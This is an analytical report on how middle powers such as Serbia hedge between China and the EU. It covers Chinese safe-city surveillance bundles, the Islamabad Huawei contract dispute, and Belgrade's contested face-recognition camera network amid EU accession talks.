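# Middle Powers Between China and the EU: Surveillance Technology and AI Governance Norms

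## What does it mean to hedge between China and the EU?

Since the early 2010s, many governments outside the European Union have bought mobile networks, data centres and police camera systems from Chinese companies, above all the telecommunications company Huawei. Many of the same governments trade heavily with the EU, take its grants or hope to join it. Ties with the EU usually bring written obligations on matters such as data protection and human rights, while Chinese suppliers sell without asking the buyer to change its laws. International relations scholars use the term "hedging" for maintaining both kinds of relationship, and they often describe the states that do it as middle powers.

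Serbia is the central example. It has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012 and has bought Huawei cameras for its police. In July 2026 it was also one of the 29 founding signatories of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. An election in October 2026 changed its government.

### Middle powers

Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces the idea of middle powers, a class of states between the great and the small, to the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero. He notes that Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it in the 1940s to win their countries a larger role in the new United Nations. He finds that there is still no agreed definition, threshold or list of members.

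Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, sort definitions of the term into four types. Functional definitions are based on a state's contribution to keeping international order, and hierarchical ones on its economy, population or armed forces. Behavioural definitions are based on a habit of working through coalitions and multilateral institutions, while identity definitions include any state that calls itself a middle power. Hierarchical definitions fit the term's usage poorly, although they sound the most objective. Canada and Australia, the classic cases, rank near the top, usually between eighth and fifteenth of about 195 states, and scholars have tended to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, whose economies are of similar size. Robertson and Carr examined six states that both scholars and policymakers call middle powers and concluded that the term no longer distinguishes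 them from other states and should be retired.

Higgott (2026), who helped to write the standard behavioural definition in 1993, now concedes that the picture of middle powers as good international citizens was always overstated. He describes today's middle powers as pragmatic, hedging between the major powers issue by issue. Writers on AI use the term even more loosely. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, uses it in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how the technology develops and who governs it.

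Serbia fits only that last sense comfortably. It has fewer than seven million people, and calling it a middle power stretches the label. Stekić and Mitić (2025), two researchers at a Belgrade institute for international politics, call it small. Laïdi and Tiberghien (2026), in *The Hedgers*, count 33 middle powers in the Global South, all among the world's fifty largest economies and outside the American alliance system. The list includes Brazil, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Malaysia but not Serbia, which by elimination falls among the 115 smaller countries in the rest of their table. They consider a single small country that hedges to insure itself interesting to analyse but of no consequence for the international system. That seems right, so Serbia's case can show how hedging works inside one government, but not that hedging states are changing the world order.

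### Hedging, and what it differs from

In finance, a trader hedges by taking a second position that pays out if the first one loses. The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who has done much to apply the idea to states, defines hedging in *Hedging via Institutions* (2022) as behaviour that maximises insurance when the stakes are high and the future is very uncertain. A hedging government avoids taking sides and tries to make that visible. It spreads its ties across as many partners as it can. It also deliberately adopts policies that counteract each other, so that it has a fallback whatever happens.

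Alliance is the easiest policy to distinguish from hedging. Kuik and Jamil (2024), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, describe its two forms. A state that balances rejects a rising power by arming itself and joining that power's opponent. A state that bandwagons accepts the rising power and aligns with it for profit or safety. Both have picked a side, which a hedger tries to put off doing.

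Hedging and neutrality both avoid picking a side, but a neutral state can do so by keeping its distance. Korolev stresses in *When Hedging Fails* that hedging involves active dealings with several powers at once. A hedger might sign a partnership with Beijing and open a chapter of accession talks with Brussels in the same year.

Bargain-hunting is hard to distinguish from hedging. A bargain-hunter takes the best price and would do so even if the great powers were on excellent terms. Kuik argues that hedgers act mainly to offset risk, and much less to maximise returns. Lim and Cooper are stricter and argue that activities that force no trade-off in a state's security choices should not count as hedging. An interior ministry that buys a Chinese camera network only because it is the cheapest on offer is bargain-hunting. If the government also wants a partner it can rely on should its EU application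 stall, and accepts some friction with Brussels as a result, the same purchase under an identical contract is part of a hedge.

The literature does not draw this line clearly either. Kuik and Jamil's more recent definition, quoted by Laïdi and Tiberghien, includes maximising returns as well as minimising risks, and Laïdi and Tiberghien think that large hedgers seek economic gains and autonomy as much as protection. Motive is also difficult to observe. Kuik calls hedging a policy without pronouncement, since a government that announced it would make both partners suspicious. Korolev adds that there may be no single decision to find, only a series of small ones.

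Applying the concept to Europe raises a further problem, because most of the theory grew out of Southeast Asia, where governments sit between the United States and China, two powers that arm against each other. China and the EU compete over contracts, standards and influence, but neither is preparing to fight the other over the Balkans. Lim and Cooper define hedging as signalling that leaves it unclear how far a state shares the great powers' security interests, which would exclude much of what Serbia does with China. *Serbia Hedging its Bets Between West and East* nevertheless applies Kuik's model to Serbia's relations with the EU, Russia and China from 2009 to 2023, and rejects the more usual description of Serbian policy as balancing. Stekić and Mitić treat China and the EU as the two main poles of Serbian foreign policy and weigh three options: hedging that leans towards China, a shift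 to bandwagoning with the EU, and a "win-win" attempt to serve both. A definition that extends beyond security interests is more useful for surveillance technology, where the argument is mostly about rules and suppliers and only partly about defence.

Hedging can also fail. Korolev judges it by whether a state keeps its territory and its freedom to decide, and counts Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych as failures on both. He attributes the greater success of hedgers such as Malaysia and Vietnam to differences in how uncertain the balance between the great powers remains, whether the state has a protector, and how prudently its leaders read the situation. Uncertainty matters most in his model. Mistakes do little harm until the great powers settle into open confrontation, after which a small state may have to choose between them quickly.

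### Which states count

Motive is hard to establish, so a test based on documents is safer. A state counts as hedging between China and the EU if it has bought significant Chinese digital or surveillance infrastructure and also has a treaty, trade or accession relationship with the EU that comes with rules.

"Significant" here means a system that a public service runs on, such as a police camera network with its control room, a government data centre or the core of a national mobile network. Chinese consumer phones do not qualify. A relationship "carries rules" if it obliges the government to do something beyond charging an agreed tariff. A candidate country's duty to adopt EU law is the strongest example, and a trade agreement with a human rights clause is a weaker one. A government does not meet the definition if it has a Huawei police network but no such agreement with Brussels, or if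 it has an association agreement but buys its systems outside China.

The test measures exposure to two sets of expectations, not intentions. It will therefore include some governments that were only looking for a good price, and Lim and Cooper would reasonably object to that. But strategic intentions, unlike contracts and treaties, are mostly undocumented. A government that chose a Chinese camera network for its price and also has an EU treaty faces the same practical question as a deliberate hedger about whose rules will govern the cameras.

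### What China offers

China supplies equipment and credit to pay for it, and has a reputation for speed. Much of this falls under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative for building infrastructure abroad. The Digital Silk Road covers networks, data centres, cameras and related services. In practice it is a loose label for many separate deals, in which Chinese companies sign the contracts and Chinese state banks often lend the money.

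Beijing also says that it does not interfere in its partners' internal affairs. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Serbia Between Brussels, Beijing, and Moscow* argues that, unlike the EU, neither China nor Russia ties its engagement to political reform, which makes both attractive to governments that want infrastructure without constraints on how they govern. Laïdi and Tiberghien agree that China's lack of interest in changing regimes has made it a convenient trading partner. They also report that when China tried to dominate other countries' foreign policy, as in Sri Lanka and the Philippines, the attempt backfired and leaders with Chinese backing lost elections. So non-interference is best read as a promise not to demand domestic reform, and China may still want other things in return.

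### What the EU offers

The EU can offer access to a large market, money and, for a few neighbours, membership. It attaches conditions to all of these, and candidates for membership must adopt most of EU law. Since December 2021 it has also had its own scheme for financing infrastructure abroad, the Global Gateway. European companies make some of the equipment in question, and Nokia and Ericsson compete directly with Huawei in mobile networks, but the EU's influence comes mostly from access to its market and the rules that go with it.

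One of those rules is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which bans some uses and sets duties for others. A candidate such as Serbia will have to bring its own law into line with the Act before joining. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, describes the Act as assertive state control over an industry in which private companies hold concentrated power. According to the report, state control is also strong in China, but companies there are in effect subordinate to the state's objectives.

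The weak point of the EU's offer is delivery. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that the EU's 2024 strategy for the Western Balkans had no clear timelines, and that this further damaged the EU's credibility with Serbian voters. A government can see quite precisely what membership would require of it but has little idea when membership would come, whereas a contract for surveillance cameras has a delivery date.

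The two offers reflect a disagreement about governance norms, which are shared expectations about how those in power ought to behave. One such norm is that the police should need a specific legal ground before matching a face on camera against a database. Another is that public order justifies identifying everyone in a square at all times. A state can follow a norm without writing it into law, and it can also ignore a norm that its laws contain.

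### The United States as a third pole

Countries choosing between China and the EU usually have to consider the United States too. For cloud services, advanced chips and the strongest AI models, the main alternative to a Chinese supplier is usually an American one. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes American policy and the large American technology companies as trying to force a binary choice of supplier. It adds that many states have hedged for decades and will probably continue to.

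The pressure has since become more formal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to models. It has 24 signatories, and the EU joined in late June 2026. Kazakhstan signed it and also joined China's WAICO. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it did, a state like Kazakhstan would find hedging harder.

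Relying on American suppliers also carries risks. Brookings cites a June 2026 US export-control order that required Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings counts Europe among the middle powers that need protection from this kind of dependence. The EU is therefore a hedger from Washington's perspective, even though it is one of the poles that Serbia hedges between.

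Serbian governments have long described their foreign policy as resting on four pillars: the EU, Russia, the United States and China. The October 2026 election has not obviously changed this. *Serbia after the vote* (2026), from the EU Institute for Security Studies, expects more constructive relations with Brussels but advises against counting on an immediate shift in foreign policy. Martinovic, in *Serbia's New Government Will Face Old Economic Dilemmas With Russia And China*, reports that dependence on Russian energy and Chinese investment may constrain the new majority. In November Serbia did not attend the EU's summit with the Western Balkans, which, according to Euronews' *Serbia's no-show at EU summit postpones foreign policy test* (2026), postponed the first real test of the new government's foreign policy.

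## What is in a bundled surveillance package?

Governments such as Serbia's usually buy Chinese surveillance systems as a bundle, in which one company, or several companies from one country, supply the equipment, software, installation, training and maintenance, often with a loan to pay for it. Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE sell such bundles as "safe cities", meaning linked systems of cameras, networks, analytic software and police command centres. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) defines a safe city by its core software, which combines camera feeds with criminal records and other government data and passes the results to a command centre, so a city that has only bought Chinese cameras does not meet the definition.

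### The layers of a safe-city system

Cameras are the easiest layer to replace. Hikvision and Dahua, both based in Hangzhou, make many of them, and Huawei sells its own. Most network cameras send video in standard formats, so a city can usually swap one brand for another and keep the rest of the system. But some newer cameras do part of the analysis themselves, and those functions may work only with the maker's software.

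Fibre-optic cable or a mobile network carries the video to the police. Building networks is Huawei's and ZTE's original business, and Huawei had been expanding Uganda's phone and internet networks for almost 15 years before it showed the government a camera system. Fibre carries any company's traffic, and other suppliers make the switches and radio equipment that connect to it, although replacing that equipment is disruptive.

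The video must then be stored. A high-definition camera sending 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, so 2,000 cameras fill some 2.6 million gigabytes in a month. Police forces therefore buy large storage systems along with the cameras, and decide how long to keep the footage. Many companies sell standard servers, but moving years of recordings from one system to another is slow.

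Analytic software lets the police search the recordings. To recognise a face, the software finds it in a frame, converts it into a string of numbers called a template, and compares this with stored templates of people on a watchlist. If the similarity between two templates passes a threshold set by the operator, the system sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. If the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 and the cameras capture 500,000 faces a day, the police get 50 false alerts daily. Number-plate recognition works in much the same way but is easier, because plates are designed to be read.

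Specialist companies often supply the recognition software even when Huawei sells the whole system. The telecoms trade publication Teleinfotoday listed the Chinese face-recognition companies YITU and SenseTime and the Australian company iOmniscient among Huawei's partners at its 2017 safe-city summit in Dubai. In Naypyidaw, the capital of Myanmar, the government installed 335 Huawei cameras and software that scans faces and number plates. Huawei says other companies provided the recognition software. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep* objects that the software would be useless without the cameras. Both points are fair, and they show that a buyer can get cameras and recognition software from different suppliers. Changing the recognition software later means making new templates from the original photographs, because one company's templates do not normally work in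 another's system.

The buyer provides the police databases. Without them, a camera network can record a stranger's face but cannot match it to a name. Supplying a criminal register or a national identity database is as much a political decision as a technical one, and the outside supplier mainly connects the database to the cameras.

The command centre is the room where officers watch screens, receive alerts and send out patrols. Its software platform is the hardest part to replace, because every other layer connects to it. Greitens reported in 2020 that one company typically provides this platform while others supply extensions or components, and that some cities mix Chinese and Western products. At the time, nobody had systematic data on who supplied which layer in which city.

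Suppliers teach officers to run the system, and the Chinese state runs its own police courses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, has counted nearly 900 police, security and paramilitary trainings that China provided to at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. Those trainings cover policing in general, so the figure gives little indication of how many officers learned to use cameras.

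Maintenance can keep the supplier involved for years, because cameras break, software needs updates and the platform develops faults. The supplier's engineers may need access to the live system to do this work. A buyer can refuse this access. The director of Malta's safe-city project said that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support. In the Philippines, the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data. Greitens found no public information on how many contracts contain such terms.

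### From sales pitch to service contract

Suppliers often initiate the sale. In September 2015 Huawei gave the Ugandan government a starter system worth about $750,000, with twenty cameras at ten points around Kampala. The Chinese ambassador stood beside President Yoweri Museveni at the launch, according to Chin and Lin (2022) in *China's Quest to Launch a New Era of Social Control*. They interpret the gift as thanks for past contracts and an advertisement for a larger system.

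Suppliers also promise results. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from a Washington think tank, describes a presentation in which Huawei claimed that violent crime fell by 15 per cent and "citizen satisfaction" rose from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent in an "XX Safe City". The presentation included no place, period or source. In Kenya, Huawei claimed a 46 per cent fall in crime in 2015 in the regions its systems covered, but the national police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

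If the ministry is interested, the two sides may sign a memorandum of understanding, which states their intentions and is usually not binding. Erie and Streinz write in *The Beijing Effect* that governments keep most Digital Silk Road memoranda private, for reasons that range from commercial secrecy to national security. Officials may therefore choose a supplier well before the public or a competitor hears of the project.

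The next step is often an agreement between the two governments. China and the Philippines signed 29 agreements during Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018. One was for "Safe Philippines", a system of 12,000 cameras that Huawei and a Chinese state contractor would build. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances Chinese exports, was to lend 19.11 billion pesos of the 20.31 billion total cost. The deal set a target of cutting crime by 15 per cent, the same figure as in Huawei's anonymous presentation.

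An agreement of this kind can replace a tender. Procurement laws generally require ministries to advertise large purchases and compare bids, but they tend to allow exceptions for national security or for deals between states. A ministry can use either exception to award a contract directly for a police system financed by a foreign state bank.

The loan usually restricts where the borrower can spend it, a practice known as tied credit. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* reports that Chinese state-backed financing requires borrowers to use Chinese suppliers. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives an example from researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain: a $250 million Eximbank loan might require the borrower to buy Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Mauritius took out a tied loan for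 a system that Huawei and Mauritius Telecom installed for the police. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* lists the loan as running for 20 years at 2 per cent interest, with a seven-year grace period.

A competitor may offer better equipment at a lower price than a bundle with tied credit, but a ministry without cash also needs a loan. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thinks this is why governments with limited administrative capacity find the bundles hard to resist. A single contract also spares them from integrating eight layers from different companies.

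The supplier then installs the system and maintains it for a fixed period under a service contract. When the contract ends, the police must renew it, maintain the system themselves or find another company that understands the equipment.

### Islamabad's safe city

The public record of one such purchase, for Pakistan's capital, is unusually full because citizens challenged it in court. In the summer of 2009 Huawei offered a surveillance system to Nadra, the National Database and Registration Authority, which keeps Pakistan's identity records. Khan (2012), in *SC declares Gilani-approved security project 'non-transparent, illegal'*, reports from the Supreme Court's judgment that Nadra told the interior ministry about the offer and suggested a cheap loan from the Chinese government or China Eximbank. On 29 December 2009 the ministry signed a contract with Huawei for $124,719,018. The prime minister,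 Yousaf Raza Gilani, had exempted it from the procurement rules, and officials had not yet prepared the project's planning document.

According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 850 million government concessional loan for Safe City*, the bank and the Pakistani government signed the loan on 17 December 2010, a year after the contract. It was worth about $128 million at the time, with 2 per cent interest, a 20-year term and a five-year grace period. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Pakistan's finance minister signed the accompanying framework agreement in front of both countries' prime ministers, and that Beijing agreed to pay subsidies directly to Eximbank for the loan. The main domestic approval, from the committee that approves Pakistan's large public projects, came only in November 2011, after the supplier had been chosen and the contract and loan signed.

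For this Pakistan was to get every layer of a safe city:

- 1,950 cameras, 500 kilometres of fibre and a 4G network linking the control room to a police response unit
- 1,500 handheld and vehicle radio sets
- face-detection, face-recognition and video-summary software
- a bomb-proof command centre of 2,900 square metres

Staff were to check suspicious people and vehicles against Nadra's records. If a suspect turned out to be dangerous, the centre would send a response force to the spot within three minutes.

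In August 2012 the Supreme Court annulled the contract. It held that the government had no valid ground for skipping a tender, that the price appeared inflated, and that other Chinese companies could have supplied similar goods. It ordered a new procurement, open to Huawei. The original petitioner, Shahid Orakzai, who had withdrawn from the case, then changed sides and asked the court to review its decision. He argued that the court should have taken into account that this was a deal between two states. The argument exposes a weakness in domestic oversight, because a government that accepted it could avoid a tender for almost anything by having a foreign state finance it.

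The evidence on price is less clear than the judgment suggests. The court cited a planning report that put the project's net present value at $72 million, against a contract price of $124.7 million, but the lower figure may be the value of the loan, not the equipment. At a discount rate of a little over 7 per cent, repaying $124.7 million on Eximbank's terms has a present value of about $72 million, so the gap could simply be the benefit of cheap credit. There is stronger evidence of overpricing in the consultation, where every department except the interior ministry had indicated that the price was at least three times the value of the equipment.

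Cheap credit would not have made up for a markup of that size. At a discount rate of about 10 per cent, AidData calculates the loan's grant element at 53 per cent, which means the repayments are worth 47 per cent of the sum borrowed. On that measure, a supplier backed by such a loan could charge roughly twice a competitor's cash price before the buyer lost out, but not three times. However, the departments compared the contract price with the price of the equipment alone, and the contract also covered services and software.

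The ruling delayed the project, but Huawei still built it. The government that took office in 2013 renegotiated with the company, and construction began in 2014. The price seems to have stayed the same, since Bhutta (2025), in *ECC flays ministry over court appeal*, still gives the contract's value as $124.719 million. The command centre was working by March 2016.

Maintenance then became a separate dispute. In May 2019 police told a Senate committee that Huawei's period of responsibility was ending and that the company wanted Nadra and the police to take over. Dawn reported from the hearing that 1,850 of 1,944 cameras were in place and 200 of those did not work. The committee's chair told the police to hold Huawei to at least ten years of maintenance. The committee also learned that project documents had gone missing. According to AidData, 95 per cent of the cameras worked by November 2021.

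Officials disagree about whether the system reduced crime. Islamabad's deputy commissioner told the senators that crime had fallen since the cameras arrived. In July 2022, senior police officers told Dawn anonymously that the system had not prevented a single crime or led to one arrest. Neither account is conclusive, because the commissioner had a project to defend and the officers gave no data.

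Pakistan still owed money for the system after it was installed. The Eximbank loan covered $118.549 million, or 95 per cent of the price, but expired before the final inspection. Eximbank refused to extend it, so Pakistan had to find the last $6.17 million itself. Huawei sued and won, the interior ministry appealed and lost, and in January 2025 Bhutta reported that a cabinet committee had approved the payment from the budget. Pakistan had also agreed with Eximbank to suspend loan repayments from July 2020 to the end of 2021. The last instalment was originally due in December 2030. The government is still adding to the system and has set aside Rs2,699.339 million for this in the current financial year, according to *Safe City Islamabad expansion gets Rs2,699.339 million in PSDP 2026-27*, from the state news agency APP.

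### Allegations in Uganda and Zambia

The most serious accusations against a Chinese supplier concern its staff rather than its cameras. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing security officials, reported that Huawei employees had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Ugandan security officials had put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Museveni. The newspaper reported that Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them intercept encrypted messages and track Wine's location. In Zambia, according to the same report, Huawei staff helped the authorities locate critical writers and read their messages, and police then arrested the writers.

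Huawei rejected the report, saying that an internal investigation had found no such conduct by its employees and that it had neither the contracts nor the capabilities for such work. The Journal did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the help, or that anything particular to Huawei's equipment made it possible.

Many later publications repeat the story, but most rely on that one investigation. Josh Chin, one of its three reporters, also co-wrote Chin and Lin. The allegation remains plausible but contested. It concerns phone hacking, which is not a normal function of a safe-city system. Both involve the support layer, because engineers who work beside the police every day can be asked for help that no contract mentions.

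### How many systems, and who else sells them

The figures that journalists and officials quote most often come from Huawei and ZTE, which both had a commercial reason to report high numbers. Huawei's 2018 annual report claimed safe-city systems in more than 700 cities across more than 100 countries and regions, triple the number in its 2015 report. ZTE claimed 160 cities in 45 countries, a figure that Chin and Lin also date to about 2019.

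Independent counts are lower than the company's. Greitens, working from company, government and media reports, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted policing platforms from any Chinese company between 2008 and 2019. CSIS identified 73 Huawei agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. The two counts are not directly comparable, because CSIS included memoranda that might never lead to an installation, and one of its agreements could cover a whole country or a single commercial development. Open sources also miss unannounced contracts. Greitens thinks the true total probably lies between the company's figure and the lower estimates from Western think tanks, which seems reasonable.

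Nobody appears to have published a newer global count on the same basis. Huawei has more recently claimed over 200 cities in more than 40 countries, and it repeated the figure of over 200 cities in 2024. Both figures refer to its broader smart-city products for running public services, so they do not show that its police business has shrunk.

Spending data are more recent but cover only part of the world. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) reports a March 2026 estimate by the Institute of Development Studies that 11 African countries had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese smart-city surveillance. Nigeria accounted for more than $470 million of it. Sales continue, and Guinea signed a $56 million agreement that same month, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

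Chinese companies entered a surveillance market that others had started, and they still share it. Chin and Lin trace the commercial trade in surveillance tools to companies from the United States, Israel, Germany, France and Canada after the attacks of September 2001. Their products, mostly spyware, were expensive, hard to use and aimed at individuals, whereas safe-city systems monitor whole populations. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) found that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia were together spending at least $1 billion a year on digital surveillance of all kinds, through contracts with American, British, EU, Israeli and Chinese companies. Western companies also supply city systems. When Huawei began a safe-city project in a business district of Metro Manila, IBM already had or was building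 smart-city projects in Makati, Cebu and Davao.

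## What happened when Serbia bought Huawei's cameras?

Serbia's interest in Chinese surveillance goes back to July 2014, when a driver in Belgrade hit and killed a young man and fled to China. Police there arrested him after face recognition reportedly helped to find him. This impressed Serbian officials, and the "Countryman" case, named after the driver's car, became an argument for building a similar system at home. The argument is narrow, because Chinese police were looking for one known suspect, which is much easier to justify than scanning everyone who crosses a square.

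### From partnership to rollout

The interior ministry and Huawei signed their partnership in 2017. The aim is to combine face recognition, number-plate recognition and other tools in one citywide system, according to European Values' *China's Digital Footprint Expands Through Serbia*, an analysis by a journalist at the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

Huawei began with a test phase of nine cameras at five locations, according to GISWatch, a regular review of digital rights around the world. In 2018 Huawei reported that it had begun the first full phase and had installed more than 100 cameras at 60 sites in Belgrade, along with systems for managing the video.

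In early 2019, the ministry announced about 1,000 cameras at 800 sites in the capital. It later raised the total to 8,100, but that figure also counts cameras in police vehicles, on officers' uniforms and in handheld devices, so the number of fixed cameras did not necessarily grow eightfold.

About 42 Serbian local governments have also bought surveillance cameras, separately from the police. A decision by the interior ministry about its system in Belgrade would therefore not determine how these governments use theirs.

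### What the ministry kept secret

The government has not published its contract with Huawei, so the public does not know the price, which software licences Serbia bought, how long maintenance lasts or whether Huawei's engineers can access the live system. In Islamabad, a court case made much of this kind of information public.

The SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights organisation in Belgrade, asked the ministry for documents under Serbia's freedom-of-information law. Officials gave unclear and contradictory answers, then refused the request. SHARE's *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019) described a case study on Huawei's website that set out the installation in detail. The figures for the test phase and the first 60 sites come from that case study. The page had disappeared from Huawei's site by 30 March 2019, shortly after SHARE wrote about it, but SHARE had kept an archived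 copy.

Huawei's case study is fairly good evidence of what Huawei installed. The company had little reason to invent a test of only nine cameras, and anyone in Belgrade could look for the rest. But suppliers' case studies are advertisements, and Huawei's claims elsewhere about falling crime have not held up well.

SHARE and its supporters ran a campaign called Hiljade kamera ("thousands of cameras"), which asked residents to report where they saw the new devices. By August 2021 activists had located at least 1,200 smart cameras, according to Euronews' *Are smart surveillance cameras protecting citizens in Belgrade?* (2021). The ministry had originally announced fewer. Mapping cameras this way can show where they are and sometimes who made them, but not which software runs behind them, and the legal dispute was mostly about the software.

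European Values reports that more recent leaked documents, obtained by RFE/RL, show the authorities still adding software and services from Huawei, often at steep discounts. Huawei may want a showcase in Europe, or it may expect to earn the money back through maintenance and upgrades. Outsiders can't tell why without seeing the contract, and the discounted price of one part is a poor guide to what the system will cost over its lifetime.

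### The missing law

Serbia's data protection law, which took effect in August 2019, closely follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It treats face templates as especially sensitive data. Before an authority begins high-risk processing, it must write an impact assessment that describes the system, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks to people's rights and the safeguards. The authority may then have to consult the independent data protection commissioner.

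In Privacy International's *Thousands of Cameras*, SHARE complains that the rollout was under way before the ministry had carried out the assessment that the law required. The ministry later produced one, but SHARE and two other Serbian organisations, Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Center for Security Policy, concluded that it met neither the formal nor the substantive conditions, according to Statewatch's *Serbia: Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*.

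In November 2019 the commissioner, Milan Marinović, also found the assessment inadequate. More importantly, he found that the ministry had no legal basis for the face recognition it planned. The ministry submitted a revised assessment in 2020, but it could not create the legal basis on its own, because only parliament can pass a law that allows the police to identify people in this way.

The police did not remove the cameras after the commissioner's finding. The ministry said it had not started using face recognition, and filming a street requires much weaker legal authority than matching faces against a database. Police could therefore lawfully use Belgrade's network for ordinary video surveillance, but not for face recognition, which had made it attractive.

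The ministry then tried to legalise biometric surveillance in public places through a draft law on internal affairs, which it published in 2021 and withdrew that September after public protest. In December 2022 it tried again with a new draft, which it withdrew before the end of the month. The two attempts suggest that the ministry was not sure it already had a legal basis, since it would otherwise have had less reason to write a new one.

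The withdrawal stopped a law that would have let police scan crowds, but it also left the critics without a law that specifically forbids this or sets detailed limits on the cameras. The general data protection law still applies, but enforcing it depends on the commissioner finding out what the police are doing.

### What the system can do and what police have done with it

To recognise faces in the street, police need suitable cameras, matching software, reference photographs and a decision to connect them. In Belgrade, the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

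Serbia undoubtedly has the cameras. According to *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a paper from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the foundation linked to the German Greens, it has enough Huawei equipment to cover practically all of the capital's public spaces. It very probably has the software too. Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, reports that the cameras came bundled with an AI system to analyse the footage. The interior ministry also has a photograph of nearly every adult, because it issues identity cards and passports.

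It is disputed whether police have connected these parts. The authorities say that they have not yet deployed face-recognition software. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Serbia* (2026), a resolution adopted on 8 July 2026, refers to the deployment of "advanced facial recognition in public spaces" through the Huawei project. The resolution gives no evidence for this beyond the project's existence, and members may have been describing what the system can do. No public log, court file or testimony shows the Belgrade system matching a protester's face to a name. According to the Böll paper, public pressure has made it harder for the authorities to switch the technology on, which fits the little that is known.

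European Values cites a 2022 RFE/RL investigation which found that officials were already using Chinese technology to track activists and protesters. Police can do this without automatic matching. An officer can recognise someone in a recording, read a number plate, or run a still from the video through separate software later. After road blockades in late 2021, people reported receiving fines although no officer had stopped them. Any of these methods could explain the fines, as could photographs on social media.

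The software that identifies faces would not have to come from Huawei. The European Parliament cites reports that the Serbian authorities spent EU pre-accession money on biometric and forensic software from Papilon, a Russian company under EU sanctions. If those reports are right, the EU helped pay for some of the identification technology that its own Parliament objects to.

### Surveillance during the protests of 2024 to 2026

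On 1 November 2024 a concrete canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia's second city, and killed 16 people. A Chinese consortium had led the work on the railway line. Students led demonstrations that continued for almost two years, and the protesters blamed the collapse on corruption in public building contracts. Surveillance of the movement is well documented, but most documented cases do not involve Huawei's cameras.

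The strongest evidence concerns phones. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and the Security Information Agency (BIA), the civilian intelligence service, had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to open the phones of activists and journalists and then install spyware called NoviSpy. In March 2025 it documented the targeting of investigative journalists with Pegasus, made by another Israeli company, NSO Group. The European Parliament relied on this work and on SHARE's when it called on Serbia to stop using illegal spyware and to investigate every case.

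Other methods were older. Shortly after the October 2026 election, the Belgrade daily Danas (relayed by Nova srpska politička misao) reported that the interior ministry's counter-terrorism service had secretly monitored and followed six students and journalists between April and November 2026. Before the vote, the students' electoral list had complained that police and prosecutors did nothing about the bugging and following of students, according to Radio 021's *Studentska lista* (2026). The European Parliament also condemned the misuse of personal data from public registers to retaliate against protesters. This misuse did not require Huawei's equipment either, because the state already held the data.

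This record may make the cameras look less important than they were. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, which a laboratory can examine. A face match is recorded on a police server, so the person affected may never learn of it and outside researchers cannot check. The lack of proof that police used face recognition against protesters is therefore only weak evidence that they did not. It is still reasonable to say that the use of spyware is proven, that claims about the use of camera footage are credible, and that live face recognition is a capability nobody has shown was used.

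### Serbia's standing with the EU

While the police expanded the camera network, Serbia was also negotiating to join the EU. The European Council had decided in June 2013 to open the talks. Candidates work through 35 chapters of EU law, and each step needs the agreement of every member state. Serbia has provisionally closed two chapters, one on research and one on education and culture. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to check whether Serbia still meets the conditions for those two.

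The European Commission assesses each candidate annually and published its latest report on Serbia on 4 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission found some preparation and partial implementation of its earlier recommendations, but also continued shortcomings in democratic institutions and no action against foreign information manipulation. In November 2024 Serbia had promised reforms to unblock Cluster 3, which covers competitiveness and inclusive growth. Members of the Parliament regretted that Serbia had left the core of these promises largely unfulfilled.

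The Commission and the European Parliament have not always agreed on Serbia. In January 2026 the Commission approved the first payment to Serbia from the Reform and Growth Facility, the EU's reform fund for the Western Balkans. At the end of that month the Serbian parliament rushed through changes to the judicial laws that weakened prosecutors' independence. The European Parliament asked the Commission to explain the payment and halt further ones, and accused it of appeasing Belgrade, but welcomed the announcement that the EU would suspend funds over the new laws.

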